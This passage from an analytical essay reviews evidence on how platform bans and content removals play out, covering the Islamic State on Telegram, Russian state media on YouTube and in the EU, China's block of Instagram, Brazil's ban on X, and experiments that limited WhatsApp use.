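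Observers disagree about how much the operation achieved. HSToday, a security trade publication, judged that such crackdowns had only a marginal impact, because Islamic State media channels soon returned to Telegram and many then ran undisturbed for seven months. GNET (2020), a research network on extremism and technology, also found that supporters had kept a presence there under continuous pressure. Both accounts are compatible with a large fall in posts, since a network can survive at a fraction of its former size. Amarasingam, Maher and Winter have better evidence on the network's size. None of these sources shows whether the removals prevented any attacks.

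A later example suggests that a group can lose much of its audience by moving. In September 2024 a neo-Nazi group with more than 13,000 Telegram subscribers started moving to a platform it considered more private. Nearly 1,000 subscribers, less than 8%, had followed by the time ISD's *Neo-Nazi accelerationists seek new digital refuge amid looming Telegram crackdown* reported on the move. More may have followed later, and the most committed members were probably among the first.

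Telegram could remove the Islamic State's channels because it can read them. WhatsApp can close a group that a member reports, but it can't search the messages in other groups for similar material. The removals also let everyone else keep using Telegram, so they disrupted ordinary users much less than a ban would.

### Whether similar channels fill the gap

Two studies of Russian state media after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine reached different conclusions about displacement. YouTube removed Russian state media channels worldwide. Golovchenko, Pedersen and Raaschou-Pedersen (2025), in *Information control on YouTube during Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, analysed more than 12 million comments on 40 Russian-language channels. Activity on the banned channels stopped, but users sought out similar content elsewhere on YouTube, which benefited less visible pro-Kremlin channels.

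The European Union banned two Russian state outlets, RT and Sputnik. Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent (2026), in *Censorship in Democracy*, studied 677,780 tweets by 146,633 users in seven European countries. They compared users connected to the outlets with users who weren't, and checked how that gap changed in EU countries and in non-EU countries, where the ban didn't apply. This removes the effect of events that influenced everyone, such as news from the war, or that influenced connected users everywhere. Pro-Russian output fell by 21.7% among connected users in the EU, and other suppliers did not replace the lost output.

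The most likely explanation for the difference is how easily people could find a substitute. Russian-speaking viewers on YouTube could easily switch to other pro-Kremlin channels, while many of the European users may have depended on RT for material to repeat. A fraudster who loses Telegram could also switch easily if most of his victims already have WhatsApp.

Both studies rely on public comments and tweets, which private messaging doesn't produce.

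### Instagram in China

A block can also push people towards things the government wanted to hide. China suddenly blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts (2018) studied what users there did next by counting Instagram posts tagged with a location in mainland China, where anyone still posting must have been using a VPN or similar tool.

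The block cut the average number of people posting each day in Hobbs and Roberts's sample by nearly half, from 6,368 to 3,376. But the number still posting was 53% of the earlier figure, a large share in a country where few people had used VPNs before. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth in China's iPhone download rankings. Hobbs and Roberts estimated very roughly that between 8 and 16 million people got around the block.

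A VPN also gave people access to everything else that China had blocked. New Twitter accounts from mainland China rose by more than 600% on the day of the block, although China had blocked Twitter since 2009. The new users first followed mostly entertainers and athletes, but by their second day they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users were. Views of banned Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, including those on the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, also rose sharply.

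To check whether the protests themselves had sent people to Twitter, Hobbs and Roberts looked at Hong Kong, where the protests were taking place but the Chinese firewall doesn't apply. They found no similar jump there. The protests had also been going on for three days before mainland sign-ups rose.

They call this the gateway effect and expect it when a block is sudden, the service is hard to replace and the authorities seldom punish people for getting round it. In *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, APARC, a research centre at Stanford, quotes Roberts calling such moments the "Achilles heel" of censorship that works through inconvenience. China had been more careful with Google, slowing it for years before blocking it completely in 2014.

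Golovchenko's results are consistent with this. Use of the banned site fell in both countries, but people who missed VKontakte could join Facebook, while Instagram had no close equivalent in China. A messenger is hard to replace because a user's contacts are on it, so a sudden ban may produce a particularly strong gateway effect. Researchers can't count location tags on WhatsApp messages, but they can track VPN downloads after any ban, and these also rose in Iran and Iraq. People who install a VPN to talk to their families can also be reached by fraudsters again.

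### X in Brazil

Brazil's supreme court banned X, formerly Twitter, from 30 August to 8 October 2024. The company had refused to remove accounts that the court accused of spreading misinformation, and it had no legal representative in the country. The company complied after 39 days. About 40 million people in Brazil had used X.

*The Partisan Effects of Social Media Bans* (Ventura, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) followed 7,471 users who often shared political news. According to reading notes on the paper, their daily tweets fell by about 70%, from 37,000 to 11,000. Left-leaning users mostly complied with the ban, while right-leaning users were much more likely to get round it. As a share of its June level, right-leaning users' activity during the ban was 5.8 times that of left-leaning users. If both groups had posted ten tweets a day in June and the left had dropped to one, the right would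 still have posted about six. About 9% of the sample never came back, and X remained more conservative for at least the rest of the year.

This differs from Ukraine, where politics made no difference. Brazil's ban grew out of a dispute between the court and supporters of the former president, Jair Bolsonaro, so staying on X became a way to take sides. The people in the Brazilian sample were also politically active, whereas Golovchenko studied ordinary users. The Brazilian study compares left-wing and right-wing users, who both lost access, so it measures the partisan gap better than the total effect. Even that gap began to open before the ban, in mid-August, as the dispute escalated.

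This suggests that banning a messenger to target political opponents may mostly remove other users. Russia's block on Telegram had a similar effect, with pro-government channels losing a larger share of their views than opposition channels.

The ban also gave researchers a rare chance to measure how many people switch services. Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2025), in *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, matched academics' X accounts to accounts on Bluesky, a similar service. About 7% of 4,021 Brazilian academics joined Bluesky in the 30 days after the ban, almost 20 times the 0.37% rate among all the academics in the study. More than nine in ten didn't open a new account that month, though some already had one and others may have gone to services the study didn't cover.

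The move to Bluesky spread to people the ban didn't affect. Academics abroad who followed at least four Brazilians on X became more likely to join Bluesky than those who followed none, and two thirds of the increase came in the first week. Quelle and colleagues found that one contact's move was usually enough to prompt someone else to join, because people could try Bluesky without giving up X.

That applies partly to messengers, since a second one is also free to install and many people already have several. But a messenger is useless until a contact has it too, whereas someone who joins Bluesky alone can still read strangers' posts. Academics who use their real names on X are also a poor guide to criminals, who don't leave public profiles for researchers to match.

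### Experiments on WhatsApp

Researchers can learn what happens on an end-to-end encrypted service by asking its users. For *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* (2025), Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues recruited more than 700 WhatsApp users in Brazil before the 2022 presidential election. They randomly chose some to turn off automatic downloads of pictures, videos and audio for three weeks and avoid opening any they received. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a later difference between them is good evidence of the restriction's effect.

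The restricted group remembered fewer of the false rumours that had circulated before the election. The drop was 0.38 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant from the middle of the group to around the 35th percentile. They also remembered less true news, but the drop was smaller. Their ability to tell true from false did not change overall, and neither did political polarisation. People who usually received a lot of political content got better at spotting false rumours, while those who received little got worse.

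A larger experiment, presented in *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* (Ventura, 2025), tested a limit on the app itself. Researchers paid participants in India, South Africa and Brazil either to avoid multimedia or to use WhatsApp for no more than ten minutes a day, for four weeks before elections in 2024. Among the 2,220 people in the final sample, exposure to misinformation and uncivil political talk fell. Ventura again reported no meaningful change in political attitudes or in people's judgement of what was true. Participants felt happier and less anxious, and spent more time on offline activities.

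These experiments are the closest to a restriction on encrypted messaging, and they suggest that greatly reducing the harmful material people see may not change their opinions. Fraud may respond differently, because a pensioner who never receives a scam call can't lose money to it. The participants had also volunteered, and their friends stayed on WhatsApp. A national ban affects everyone at once, whether or not they agree, so people have more reason to get round it and to move together to another app.
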